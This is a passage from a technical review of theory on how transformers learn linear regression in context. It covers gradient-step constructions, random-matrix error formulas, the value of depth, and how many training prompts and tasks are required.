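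Prompt length can affect the result even when a construction is based on an exact formula. The earlier July 2026 version of *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) included the query token in the attention sums. The query distorts the means and the covariance by an amount proportional to 1/n, so that construction works only for long prompts. A network trained with a penalty favouring small weights mainly used this scheme, but Hagiwara could not fully explain its weights. The November version masks the query out of the sums, so the construction no longer needs long prompts, and it accounted for the trained network.

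The method does not extend directly to many input variables. Layer normalization divides all the entries of a token by one number, whereas least squares in d dimensions needs the inverse of a d × d matrix. The construction also requires some extremely large weights and others close to zero, because ε has to be small enough not to affect the standard deviation.

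## When the examples are about as many as the dimensions

How much extra layers help depends on the context ratio α = n/d. For isotropic inputs and unlimited training data, random matrix theory gives the error of one gradient step, of many steps and of ridge regression at any fixed α. The formulas describe the limit where n and d grow together, but they are fairly accurate even at moderate sizes. For one step on noiseless prompts with d = 20 and n = 40, the limiting formula gives an error of 0.333, and the exact error is 0.344.

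### The eigenvalues of a short prompt

At fixed α, each entry of the sample covariance S = XᵀX/n approaches the matching entry of the identity as n grows, but S as a whole does not converge to the identity. With n = d = 1,000, a typical off-diagonal entry is only about 0.03 from zero. But S has a million entries, and their small errors together spread its eigenvalues from almost 0 to almost 4.

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of the eigenvalues as well as their range. As n and d grow with α fixed, the histogram of the eigenvalues of S settles into the curve

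ρ(s) = (α/(2πs)) √((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)), with s± = (1 ± 1/√α)².

If α is below 1, the curve describes only a fraction α of the eigenvalues. The rest are exactly zero and correspond to directions in which the prompt contains no information.

The eigenvalues have mean 1 and variance 1/α, so they concentrate at 1 only as α → ∞. At α = 1, a fifth of them are below 0.1 and the largest are near 4.

The law fixes the eigenvalues of S but not its eigenvectors, which point in new random directions in every prompt, so S stays random however large n and d become. Training can fit a layer to the typical number of weak directions, but a fixed matrix cannot selectively strengthen directions that change with each prompt. This is why the learned preconditioner for isotropic inputs is only a scalar step size η.

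### One step against ridge regression

In a direction with eigenvalue s, one step from zero leaves a fraction 1 − ηs of the true coefficient unlearned. It also adds some label noise. Averaged over all directions, the excess error is

E[(1 − ηs)²] + η²σ²/α = 1 − 2η + η²(1 + (1 + σ²)/α).

The right-hand side uses only the mean of s, which is 1, and the mean of s², which is 1 + 1/α. It is smallest at η = α/(α + 1 + σ²), which gives the one-step error quoted earlier,

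(1 + σ²)/(α + 1 + σ²).

Lu and colleagues derived a much longer formula that accounts for limited training data. It reduces to this one, plus the label noise, when training prompts and tasks are unlimited.

With the optimal penalty, ridge regression leaves a fraction σ²/(αs + σ²) of the coefficient unlearned in each direction, where s is that direction's eigenvalue. The expected error in that direction, including the error caused by noise, is the same fraction of the coefficient's prior variance. Averaging this error over the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the closed formula of Dobriban and Wager quoted earlier.

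After a single step, the unlearned fraction 1 − ηs is a straight line in s, while the ridge fraction falls quickly and then flattens out. At α = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the line falls from 1 at s = 0 to −0.78 at s = 4, so the step overshoots badly in the strongest directions and does almost nothing in the weakest. The ridge fraction falls from 1 to 0.06 over the same range.

The next table compares excess errors. The last column divides the error of one step by that of ridge regression.

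| α | One step, no noise | OLS, no noise | One step, σ² = 0.25 | Optimal ridge, σ² = 0.25 | Ratio with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.926 | 0.921 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.640 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.390 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.385 | 0.175 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.027 | 4.12 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0123 | 0.0025 | 4.90 |

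Without noise, the difference between one step and OLS is largest at α = 1, where one step explains half of the signal's variance and OLS explains all of it. OLS explains a share α of the variance below α = 1 and all of it above, while one step explains α/(1 + α). At both α = 0.1 and α = 10, one step therefore explains 91% as much variance as OLS.

The two methods give similar results when there are far fewer or far more examples than dimensions, but for different reasons. A few random inputs in many dimensions are almost orthogonal, so the examples barely interfere and one step size suits them all. A very large number of inputs covers all directions almost evenly, so one step size again works well. But near α = 1, the inputs overlap a great deal and still leave some directions nearly untouched.

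With label noise, the gap between one step of gradient descent and ridge regression is largest at somewhat longer prompts. At σ² = 0.25, one step is 0.17 worse than ridge regression at α = 1 and 0.21 worse near α = 1.85.

Both errors go to zero as α grows, but the ratio of the one-step error to the OLS error rises towards (1 + σ²)/σ², which is five at this noise level. One step therefore approximates OLS on long prompts in absolute error but not in relative error.

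### What further steps add

Noiseless prompts allow a simple formula for any number of steps. If each step can have its own size, the lowest possible error after L steps is

1/(1 + α + α² + … + αᴸ).

This follows from the orthogonal polynomials of the Marchenko–Pastur law. For L = 1 it gives the one-step error 1/(1 + α), and at α = 1 it gives the bound 1/(L + 1) used earlier. As L grows, it tends to 1 − α when α < 1 and to zero when α > 1, the OLS error in both cases.

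If all steps must have the same size, the best size is α/(1 + α) for any number of steps. This is because the law's density ρ(s), when multiplied by s, is a half-ellipse symmetric about 1 + 1/α, and the best step size is the reciprocal of that centre. Two steps of this size leave an error of (1 + 2α)/(1 + α)³.

| α | Two equal steps, no noise | Two steps of the best sizes, no noise | Steps of the best sizes to come within 0.01 of OLS, no noise | Two equal steps, σ² = 0.25 | Ratio to optimal ridge |
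|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.902 | 0.901 | 1 | 0.922 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 5 | 0.659 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 99 | 0.452 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.143 | 6 | 0.252 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 2 | 0.038 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0027 | 1.06 |

In the fourth column, prompts with half or twice as many examples as dimensions need five or six steps. Prompts with equal numbers of each (α = 1) need 99, because some of the eigenvalues are arbitrarily close to zero.

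The last column shows that a second step removes most of the disadvantage relative to ridge regression on long prompts. After one step, the error from the unlearned signal is about 1/α. The second step reduces this to order 1/α². The remaining error, about σ²/α, comes from label noise and is shared by OLS and ridge regression. For large α at this noise level, one layer has about five times the error of ridge regression, while two layers are almost as good as ridge.

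The 12-layer network of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.02 at n = d = 20. At α = 1 in high dimension, twelve equal steps of gradient descent leave an error of 0.16, and twelve steps of the best sizes leave 0.077. Plain gradient descent at one step per layer would therefore not explain the network's error, even if each layer had its own step size.

### Do trained layers take these steps?

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses what a stack of linear attention layers learns at fixed α. In its main model, all L layers share one matrix Γ, and each layer changes the labels but not the inputs, so the model cannot implement GD++. The model is trained by gradient flow from Γ = 0.

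For isotropic inputs and tasks, they found that Γ remains a multiple of the identity throughout training, since nothing in the data favours one direction over another. Training therefore adjusts only one number, and the trained model performs L steps of gradient descent with the best common step size. With label noise, the best step is smaller, because stopping short of the least-squares solution regularises the estimate.

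Bordelon and colleagues compared this theory with linear attention models trained by stochastic gradient descent at d = 32. The models' final losses were close to the predictions, and extra layers helped most around α = 1. As α → ∞, one layer reaches the same limiting loss as any deeper stack, so they conclude that depth helps on isotropic data only when α is finite.

That conclusion applies to the limit, where every depth has the same error. At any finite α above 1, each additional step of the best size still divides the noiseless error by roughly α or more. At α = 10, a second layer reduces the error from 0.091 to 0.016, even when both steps are the same size. The second layer is useful if an error of 0.091 is too large.

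The preprint contains a mistake that affects comparisons with other papers. The final loss of one layer is given as (1 + α)⁻², but the general formula with L = 1 gives 1/(1 + α). At α = 1, these equal 0.25 and 0.5. The squared expression probably comes from an appendix, where the loss of a single layer is the squared distance between Γ and the identity, which is the error the layer would have on an infinitely long test prompt. On prompts of the training length, the randomness of S increases this error.

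Bordelon and colleagues also considered layers with separate matrices. If all the layers start from the same values, gradient flow on noiseless data keeps them equal, so having separate matrices makes no difference. But unequal steps can do better. At α = 1, two steps of size ½ leave an error of 0.375, while steps of size 1 and ⅓ leave 0.333. Any small difference between the two steps lowers the loss, so the equal solution is a saddle point. Layers that start from different random weights would probably move away from it.

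Even when the layers must share their weights, a multiple of the identity isn't always the best choice. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) studies two such layers in two dimensions. With fewer than 15 examples, every global minimum of the loss is a diagonal matrix. With 15 or more, the best matrix also has a skew-symmetric part, which rotates the direction of each gradient step. Gradient flow from zero cannot find this solution in the isotropic case because it stays on multiples of the identity.

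Ott fitted a formula to the number of examples at which the rotation first appears. For a fixed number of layers, this threshold grows like d^1.44, faster than d. If the formula holds beyond the small cases, the effect disappears at fixed α when the dimension is large. The equal-step theory would then describe tied layers well in high dimension, but not in very small models.

### Repeating a layer trained for one step

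The best common step size doesn't depend on the number of steps, so a layer trained to take one step should also work when applied repeatedly. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses this repetition as a simple model of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The paper's linear attention layer learns to improve an estimate of w rather than to predict a label. At test time, each new estimate is added to the prompt as a token, and the layer uses it to compute the next one.

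With unlimited training tasks, the paper's formula for the error after many repetitions tends to the error of noiseless OLS, which is 1 − α when α < 1 and zero when α > 1. The paper distinguishes exponential from polynomial improvement, and the Marchenko–Pastur law shows where each occurs in the noiseless case. For the slowest directions that the prompt covers, each repetition multiplies the squared error by 4α/(1 + α)², which is 0.33 at α = 10 and 0.89 at α = 2. At α = 1 the factor is 1, and the average error after t repetitions falls only as 1/√(πt).

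The factor of 1 also puts α = 1 on the border of instability, where von Oswald and colleagues' repeated layer diverged. With limited training data, repetition can become unstable at other context ratios too. Takanami and Pehlevan find that more repetitions can then increase the error, an effect they call overthinking.

### Depth on long prompts with other priors

The results so far assume that w has a Gaussian prior with equal variance in all directions and that the inputs are isotropic. A different input covariance changes these results little on long prompts if all prompts share it, because one layer can learn the matching preconditioner. Bordelon and colleagues show that depth can help at any prompt length if the covariance changes between prompts.

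Changing the prior on w can also make depth useful on long prompts. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) let n → ∞ with d fixed, so S becomes the identity and repeating gradient steps no longer helps. To keep the task from becoming trivial, they increase the noise variance in proportion to n. Each layer in their model can collect only a few numbers from the whole prompt, and each number amounts to a noisy measurement of w along one direction. They compare a single layer that makes M measurements at once with M layers that make one each.

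For a Gaussian prior, the two designs are equally good. The remaining uncertainty about w depends on which directions the model has measured, not on the results, so earlier results don't help the model choose the next direction. The best plan is to measure the M directions in which w varies most, and one layer can do that as well as many.

The researchers then constructed a prior for which the results do matter. Each task vector corresponds to a path from the root of a binary tree to one of its leaves, and each branching point has its own coordinate. In their main example the tree has eight levels, which gives 255 coordinates and 256 possible task vectors. Each vector has eight non-zero entries, one per level. The sign of an entry determines which branch the path takes, and so which coordinate is non-zero at the next level. The entries shrink from level to level.

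A deep network can follow the path by measuring the root coordinate first, reading off the sign, and then measuring the one coordinate that matters at the next level. A single layer has to choose all its measurements in advance. It can measure one direction that combines all the coordinates at a level, but this weakens the signal relative to the noise, especially at deeper levels, which have more coordinates. With the noise used in the example, a rough calculation gives a limit of about 2.8 levels for these combined measurements and 5.6 for a network that follows the path.

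Raj and Reddy trained three kinds of network to test this. The first had M layers, with a feed-forward block between measurements. The second had a single layer with M measurements and the same kind of feed-forward blocks, and the third had a single layer and no feed-forward blocks. On a Gaussian prior, all three had about the same loss. On the tree prior, the deep network did better than the best single-layer strategy the researchers could compute, but did not match the strategy of following the path exactly. The single layer with feed-forward blocks performed almost exactly as the theory predicted for measurements chosen in advance.

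While the deep network processed a prompt from one leaf, they also replaced the keys of its later layers, which determine what those layers measure, with keys recorded on a prompt from another leaf. The loss rose sharply if the two paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. It hardly changed if the leaves were close together or the replacement began late. This is good evidence that what the network measures depends on earlier results. The advantage of depth also appeared in conventional linear and softmax transformers.

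The result depends on the limit on how many numbers a layer can collect. A single layer that could collect d numbers could pass on the whole vector (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, which in this regime contains all the prompt's information about w. A sufficiently powerful feed-forward block could then compute the answer for any prior. With 255 coordinates and only a few measurements, no single layer in the experiment could pass on the whole vector.

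Raj and Reddy note that Bordelon and colleagues had also shown one layer to be optimal for Gaussian priors, but this is true only for long prompts, in the limit α → ∞. Both tables above also use a Gaussian prior, and at α = 1 one layer leaves half of the variance unexplained, while a deep stack could leave almost none. Depth helps to invert S in the proportional regime, and on long prompts with a structured prior it can help to decide which information to collect.

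### Correlated examples and effective context length

A prompt contains less information when neighbouring examples resemble each other, as they usually do in text or in measurements taken over time, than it would with the same number of unrelated examples. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much shorter such a prompt effectively is for linear attention in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*.

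Let K be the n × n matrix of correlations between the positions in the prompt, so that independent examples have K = I. The strength of the correlations enters through one number, k₂ = tr(K²)/n. It is 1 for independent examples and larger otherwise. If the query is independent of the examples, the model's error equals that on a prompt of independent examples with length

n_eff = n(1 + σ²)/(k₂ + σ²).

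When training data is unlimited, the formula follows from the calculation for a single step. Correlations leave the mean of the eigenvalues of S at 1 but raise their variance from 1/α to k₂/α. The excess error of the best step becomes

(k₂ + σ²)/(α + k₂ + σ²),

which is the earlier formula with α replaced by n_eff/d. The noise term doesn't change, because the label noise is still independent from one example to the next. Correlations therefore cost less when the labels are very noisy.

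Suppose that the correlation between two examples decays exponentially with their distance in the prompt, falling by a factor of e every five positions. Then k₂ is about 5.1. At σ² = 0.25, the effective prompt length is 24% of the actual length, so a prompt with α = 10 is equivalent to about 2.4 independent examples per dimension. The error after one step rises from 0.111 to 0.347.

Letey and colleagues derived the formula for linear attention, but in their experiments it also held approximately for softmax attention. They point out that the error in classical regression depends on K in a more complicated way. For noiseless OLS, correlated examples span as many dimensions as independent ones as long as K is invertible, so the error is still 1 − α below α = 1 and zero above. The correlations that affect a single gradient step as much as removing three quarters of its examples don't change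 the error of OLS, so correlated prompts could help distinguish the two methods at context ratios where their errors on independent examples are nearly equal.

The theory requires correlations that are short compared with the prompt. If they extend over a fixed share of the prompt, k₂ grows with n, and the effective number of examples no longer grows in proportion to the dimension. The theory's predictions can then fail in simulations.

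Correlations between the query and the examples instead lower the error, because the labels of examples that resemble the query give direct information about its label. The gain was modest for linear attention and much larger for softmax attention. The researchers suggest that softmax can concentrate its weight on the most informative examples, whereas linear attention can use them only through averages over the whole prompt.

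## How many training prompts the learned step needs

Most of the error calculations so far for one gradient step assume unlimited training prompts, which makes the learned matrix Γ the best one possible. With only N prompts, training has to estimate Γ from random data. Lu and colleagues calculated the effect on one layer of linear attention and found that N has to grow like d².

### A regression across prompts

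The layer computes the average z = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ from a prompt's examples and predicts x′ᵀΓz for the query x′. This prediction is the sum of Γ_ab x′_a z_b over all pairs of coordinates a and b, so it is linear in the entries of Γ. Each training prompt supplies the d² products x′_a z_b and one label for the query, so fitting Γ to N prompts is a linear regression with N equations and d² unknowns.

Lu and colleagues add a penalty on the squared entries of Γ, which makes the fit a ridge regression. This regression is separate from the one inside each prompt, which estimates d coefficients from n examples.

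They reach this form by simplifying the layer slightly. The full output has two more terms with a weight vector that singles out one direction of the inputs. They set this vector to zero because the inputs and tasks have no preferred direction. They keep a term that uses the average squared label. This term adds d unknowns to the d² in Γ and makes little difference when d is large.

The number d² reflects the lack of built-in assumptions about the structure of Γ. For isotropic inputs, the best Γ is a multiple of the identity, so a designer who knew this would have only one number to fit. Lu and colleagues point out that fixing Γ at the identity, with no training, should work well on long prompts. But a layer with d = 20 has to learn from data that 380 of the 400 entries in Γ should be zero.

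### The error with limited training

Lu and colleagues get exact formulas by letting d go to infinity while keeping α, κ and τ = N/d² fixed. For the main formulas, they also let the penalty on Γ shrink to zero, which gives the minimum-norm fit when there are fewer prompts than unknowns.

If every prompt has its own task vector, κ is effectively infinite and their formula becomes much simpler. Let V be the total error of the best single step after unlimited training, including the label noise:

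V = σ² + (1 + σ²)/(α + 1 + σ²).

With N training prompts, the total test error is

(1 + σ² − V)(1 − τ) + V/(1 − τ) for τ < 1,

Vτ/(τ − 1) for τ > 1.

When τ > 1, limited training therefore multiplies the error by τ/(τ − 1). Compared with unlimited training, the error is twice as large with 2d² training prompts and 10% larger with 11d². For d = 20, these are 800 and 4,400 prompts.

This fits von Oswald and colleagues' results at d = 10. The factor τ/(τ − 1) is 4.6 at 128 training prompts, which were too few for the trained model to match gradient descent. It is 1.05 at 2,048 prompts, above which the match was close. Garg and colleagues trained their main network on far more prompts (τ = 80,000) than a single layer of this kind would need.

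### Which steps are heuristic

Lu and colleagues do not fully prove their formulas. The derivation needs the inverse of a random matrix with about d² rows, built from all the training prompts. They estimate this inverse by leaving out one prompt at a time and replacing random quantities with their averages. They write the resulting errors as five terms and state what a proof would have to show about each, but do not prove that the terms vanish.

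To get the part of the error that is quadratic in Γ, they differentiate an approximate formula and assume, again without proof, that the derivative is accurate too. They also give all task vectors the same length in the derivation, although the model draws them from a Gaussian. In their simulations, this made no visible difference above about d = 80, and simulated errors at d = 100 agreed closely with the theory.

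### The error peak at τ = 1

The simplest case has prompts so long and tasks so varied that α and κ are both infinite. V is then just σ², and the total test error is

1 − τ + σ²/(1 − τ) for τ < 1,

σ²τ/(τ − 1) for τ > 1.

Once the noise floor is subtracted, these are the errors of minimum-norm OLS given earlier, with N/d² in place of n/d. The same substitution in Dobriban and Wager's formula gives the error with the best ridge penalty on Γ. For σ² = 0.01, the total errors are:

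| Training-prompt ratio τ | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Without a penalty, the error falls to 0.20 at τ = 0.9, grows without limit as τ approaches 1, and falls again beyond that. Statisticians call this pattern double descent. It happens for the same reason as in OLS near n = d. The data barely constrain some combinations of the unknowns, so the fit gives them large values to reproduce label noise.

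Short prompts make the peak worse, because whatever a single step cannot predict acts as extra noise in the regression for Γ. At α = 1, V is 0.5 even when the labels are noiseless. The test error is then 5.5 at τ = 1.1, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The peak also appears when the model is tested on the training tasks, so it is not caused by a failure to handle new task vectors.

The almost free combinations come from directions in which the training loss has almost no curvature. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solved the training of a similar layer for a finite number of prompts, N, each with its own noiseless task. When N is less than d², the loss is completely flat in d² − N directions. When N was exactly d², the smallest non-zero curvature in their experiment was about 10⁻⁷, and the gap between test and training error, relative to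 the training error, peaked.

### How regularisation removes the peak

A ridge penalty adds the same curvature in every direction, so no combination of entries is left nearly unconstrained. In the table, the best penalty lowers the error at τ = 0.99 from 1.01 to 0.11 and hardly changes it at τ = 0.5 or 2. Lu and colleagues found the same effect in simulations at α = 10, where larger penalties flattened the peak.

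Bai and Huang also trained with a penalty, at d = 10 and n = 100. With 10 prompts, the test error rose during training while the training error fell close to zero. With 100 prompts (τ = 1), the test error fell throughout. By their formulas, however, the penalty was strong enough that it would shrink the learned step to about a tenth of its best size even with unlimited prompts, so the experiment shows stability at τ = 1 but not accurate regression.

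The peak depends on training to convergence on a fixed set of prompts. Lu and colleagues expect it to disappear when every update uses fresh data, as in most training of large language models.

### When longer prompts raise the error

With a new task in every training prompt, the formulas above always give a lower error for larger α. With a limited set of tasks, longer prompts can make the layer worse on new ones, even though training and test prompts have the same length. For κ = 0.5, τ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, the full formula of Lu and colleagues gives these total errors:

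| Context ratio α | Total error on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 |

This happens because short prompts regularise Γ. At κ = 0.5, the training tasks span only half of the d directions. In a short prompt, the average z also has a random component in the other directions, which affects the fit like a ridge penalty of size (1 + σ²)/α. In a long prompt this component is tiny, and Γ can fit the label noise by multiplying it by huge entries. A new task has a full-sized component in the same directions, which those entries magnify.

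With noisy labels, longer prompts can also increase the error when there are slightly more tasks than dimensions. At κ = 1.1, τ = 2 and σ² = 0.25, the total error is 1.3 at α = 10 but tends to 3.0 for very long prompts.

When κ is below both 1 and τ, the error grows without limit only because the formula takes the penalty to zero before taking the prompt length to infinity. In the reverse order, the error in the first example tends to 0.51. Lu and colleagues report that simulations with a very small penalty follow the growing error curve, so the penalty has to be large enough to replace the regularisation that short prompts provided. They do not determine how the penalty should change with prompt length.

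### Tests on softmax transformers

To test whether the d² rule holds outside their simplified model, Lu and colleagues trained several larger networks at d = 20, 40 and 80. One was a linear attention layer with separate key, query and value matrices, and another used softmax attention alone. The deeper networks had two or three blocks, each with one softmax head and a small feed-forward network. They trained each network on a fixed set of prompts until the training error settled, typically after 10,000 passes through the data. Each prompt had a new task, with α = 1 and σ² = 0.01.

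Every architecture showed double descent. When the researchers plotted the test error against N/d², the curves for the three dimensions roughly coincided. They also located the point where the network could no longer fit all its training prompts, and fitted a power of d to it:

| Network | Fitted power of d |
|---|---|
| Linear attention, all matrices trained | 1.87 |
| Softmax attention only | 1.66 |
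| Two softmax blocks | 2.13 |
| Three softmax blocks | 2.08 |

The exponent for softmax attention alone is the furthest from 2. Going from d = 20 to d = 80 would multiply its threshold by 10, whereas a d² rule would multiply it by 16. The deeper networks are much closer to the d² rule.

These experiments are good evidence that the number of prompts should be measured in units of d², but weaker evidence that the networks learn a gradient step. All of these networks have weight matrices of about d by d, so the number of parameters also grows like d². A network that learned something other than a gradient step could lose its ability to fit the training set at a similar point. An experiment that changed d while keeping the network's width fixed would separate the two explanations.

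### Counting targets instead of prompts

Two later papers need only about d training prompts, rather than d², because each prompt gives the network more values to predict. In the model of Lu and colleagues, a prompt has one query and so provides one number to fit.

Bordelon and colleagues put about d queries in each prompt and hide the label of every query. They show that training then succeeds with a number of prompts proportional to d. Since each prompt has about d hidden labels to predict, the total number of hidden labels is still about d².

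Takanami and Pehlevan get the same count by asking the layer for the task vector w, which has d coordinates. Each row of Γ then has its own regression, with d unknowns and one equation per prompt. For noiseless prompts, their formula gives a one-step error of

κ/((κ − 1)(1 + α)),

where κ is both the number of tasks per dimension and the number of prompts per dimension, because every training prompt has a new task. (They write τ for this ratio.) With one query per prompt, the noiseless error above τ = 1 is

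τ/((τ − 1)(1 + α)).

The two formulas are identical if κ and τ are both read as the number of targets per unknown.

| Training format | Targets per prompt | Prompts needed | Total targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, Lu and colleagues | 1 | about d² | about d² |
| Many queries, Bordelon and colleagues | about d | about d | about d² |
| Predicting w, Takanami and Pehlevan | d | about d | about d² |

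The extra targets still save data. At fixed α, a prompt contains about d labelled examples, so d² prompts contain about d³ examples, while d prompts contain only about d². The usual training method, in which the network predicts every label in the prompt, also benefits. The saving is limited because all the targets in a prompt share one task vector, so d prompts can contain at most d different tasks.

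### Repeating the step at inference

Errors in Γ matter more when the layer applies it many times, as in Takanami and Pehlevan's chain-of-thought model. The layer trains on a single update of its estimate of w, starting from zero, and repeats that update at inference. The intermediate tokens are vectors of coefficients, so the model represents only the repeated refinement in chain-of-thought, not the language.

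For a noiseless test prompt with sample covariance S = XᵀX/n, the error after t repetitions is

w − w(t) = (I − ΓS)ᵗ w.

Each repetition multiplies the error by the same matrix. The error shrinks to zero if all the eigenvalues of this matrix are below 1 in absolute value, but even a small error eventually grows if any are above 1. Training on too few tasks leaves random errors in Γ that can push the absolute values of some eigenvalues above 1.

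Takanami and Pehlevan derived a critical task ratio κ_c that separates the two cases when κ exceeds 1. Without label noise, their formula reduces to

κ_c = 1 + (α + 3)/(α(α − 1)) for α > 1,

κ_c = 2(1 + α)/(1 − α) for α < 1.

| Context ratio α | Critical number of training tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4d |
| 0.5 | 6d |
| 0.9 | 38d |
| 1 | unbounded |
| 1.1 | 38d |
| 2 | 3.5d |
| 10 | 1.14d |

What repetition achieves depends on both α and κ:

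- With α > 1 and κ > κ_c, the error falls exponentially to zero.
- With α > 1 and κ exactly at κ_c, it still falls to zero, but only like 1/√t.
- With α < 1 and κ > κ_c, it levels off, because the prompt does not determine w. The floor is (1 − α)(κ − 1)/(κ − 2) without noise. At α = 0.5 and κ = 10 this is 0.56, slightly above the 0.5 that OLS would leave.
- With κ < κ_c, the error may fall at first but eventually grows (overthinking).

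The critical number is unbounded at α = 1 because even a perfectly trained step is on the edge of instability there. Label noise in training makes the learned step smaller, so repeating it at α = 1 can be stable with enough tasks.

A few repetitions may not reveal whether more would be harmful. The following errors come from the same theory for noiseless prompts with α = 2, where κ_c is 3.5:

| Training tasks | One step | Two steps | Many steps |
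|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2d | 2.00 | 3.64 | grows |
| 2d | 0.67 | 0.43 | eventually grows |
| 10d | 0.37 | 0.20 | tends to zero |
| unlimited | 0.33 | 0.19 | tends to zero |

With 2d tasks, the second step still removes about a third of the error, even though the process is unstable. As the number of tasks approaches the critical value (κ = κ_c) from below, the best number of repetitions grows without limit, in proportion to 1/(κ_c − κ).

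Longer prompts can also make repetition less safe. With 5d training tasks, the formulas predict that repetition eventually does harm for every α between about 0.43 and 1.69. A prompt with α = 0.4 therefore gives a better result after many repetitions than one with α = 1.2, which has three times as many examples.

This theory also relies on unproved approximations, including a condition that determines the long-run behaviour. Takanami and Pehlevan compared its predictions with trained linear and softmax attention models at d = 50, using up to 20 repetitions for the overall comparison. Both models improved, levelled off or got worse roughly where the theory predicted. The softmax model's error fell more gradually than predicted. They suggest that softmax limits the size of each update, which would also explain why their formula predicts that model's rate of improvement poorly.

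### Training with more repetitions

The layer in this theory trains on a single step and repeats it only at inference. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a linear attention layer that also repeats its step during training, with supervision only on the final answer. They found that training with more repetitions can improve the learned algorithm even when the training error is already zero.

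Their result assumes infinitely long noiseless prompts and unlimited training data. In half of the training prompts the inputs have variance γ₁ in every direction, and in the other half γ₂. The test uses a different variance γ. They restrict the layer's two trainable matrices to a simple form and consider an even number of repetitions t. Every layer with the lowest training loss then has zero error on both training variances. Its squared error at the test variance, relative to the size of w, is

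[((a − γ)ᵗ − bᵗ)/(aᵗ − bᵗ)]²,

where a is the average of γ₁ and γ₂, and b is half the distance between them. For any γ between 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ other than the training values, this error falls as t increases.

Suppose the training variances are 1 and 3. A layer trained with two repetitions learns an update that would converge to 4w/3 if it continued. At variance 1 its estimates are 2w/3 and then w, and at variance 3 they are 2w and then w. It gives the right answer in both cases only because it stops after two steps. At a test variance of 0.5, its squared error is 0.17. If the layer is trained with eight repetitions instead, its update converges to 1.004w and the error falls to 0.009. This layer is much closer to ordinary gradient descent, which converges to w.

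The two results concern different sources of error. Takanami and Pehlevan keep the input distribution the same and find that repetition at inference magnifies the errors left by too few tasks. Xue and colleagues assume unlimited data, which removes those errors, and find that repetition during training rules out some solutions that work only on the training distribution. Because of that assumption, their theorem does not estimate how many prompts such a layer needs.

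Xue and colleagues also looked for the effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model they trained by reinforcement learning to find the roots of polynomials. Allowing more than 256 tokens of reasoning during training brought no clear gain on new problems of the same kind, but accuracy on a different kind of arithmetic problem kept improving up to the largest training limit of 4,096 tokens. The pattern remained when every model could use 4,096 tokens at test time, so the gain came from longer reasoning in training and not only from more computation at test time.

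## How many different tasks training must contain

If training uses only k task vectors, a transformer gets a lower training error by memorizing them than by learning a general regression method. Trained transformers still often solve new tasks well when k is large enough.

### Ridge regression and the memorising estimator

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, compared transformers with the best possible predictor for each case. For new tasks from the Gaussian prior, this is ridge regression with penalty dσ². For prompts that reuse the training tasks w₁, …, w_k, it is the memorising estimator, the posterior average over those tasks:

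ŵ = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ, where pⱼ is proportional to exp(−‖y − Xwⱼ‖²/(2σ²)).

The main network had 8 layers and trained on prompts of 16 pairs with d = 8, so α went up to about 2. The noise variance was about 3% of the signal variance. The number of tasks k went up to 2²⁰, about a million. The standard run used 128 million prompts regardless of k, with new inputs and noise in each prompt.

With up to about 64 tasks, the network performed like the memorising estimator, which is optimal on training tasks but poor on new ones. With more tasks, it did much better than the memorising estimator on new tasks but somewhat worse on training tasks. With enough tasks, it closely matched ridge regression on both.

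The team then increased the number of prompts while keeping k fixed. More prompts per task should favour memorisation, and they did when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768). Above that threshold, more prompts brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising estimator would have had a lower training loss.

Insufficient training could explain the threshold, so Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller 4-layer network for four times as long. Its threshold stayed between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. With few tasks, the network approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away, and the time of closest approach grew roughly as k^0.47. Above the threshold, the network kept getting closer to ridge regression until training ended.

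Imprecise storage of the task vectors doesn't explain the results either. The team replaced each stored vector in the memorising estimator with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, while widening the main network had no effect. Larger networks can presumably store more tasks, at least up to a point.

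The threshold also rose with the dimension. It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks at d = 8, 16 and 32, which is a task ratio κ of about 2,000 in each case. This suggests that the required number of tasks grows in proportion to d, though three dimensions are too few to establish a scaling law.

### A bound for tasks that never repeat

*How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound for one layer of linear attention. It assumes Gaussian inputs with a shared covariance, a Gaussian prior on w and a fixed prompt length. The layer's only parameter is the matrix Γ, which makes the training loss convex. The layer is trained by a single pass of stochastic gradient descent with a decreasing step size, using one prompt per task.

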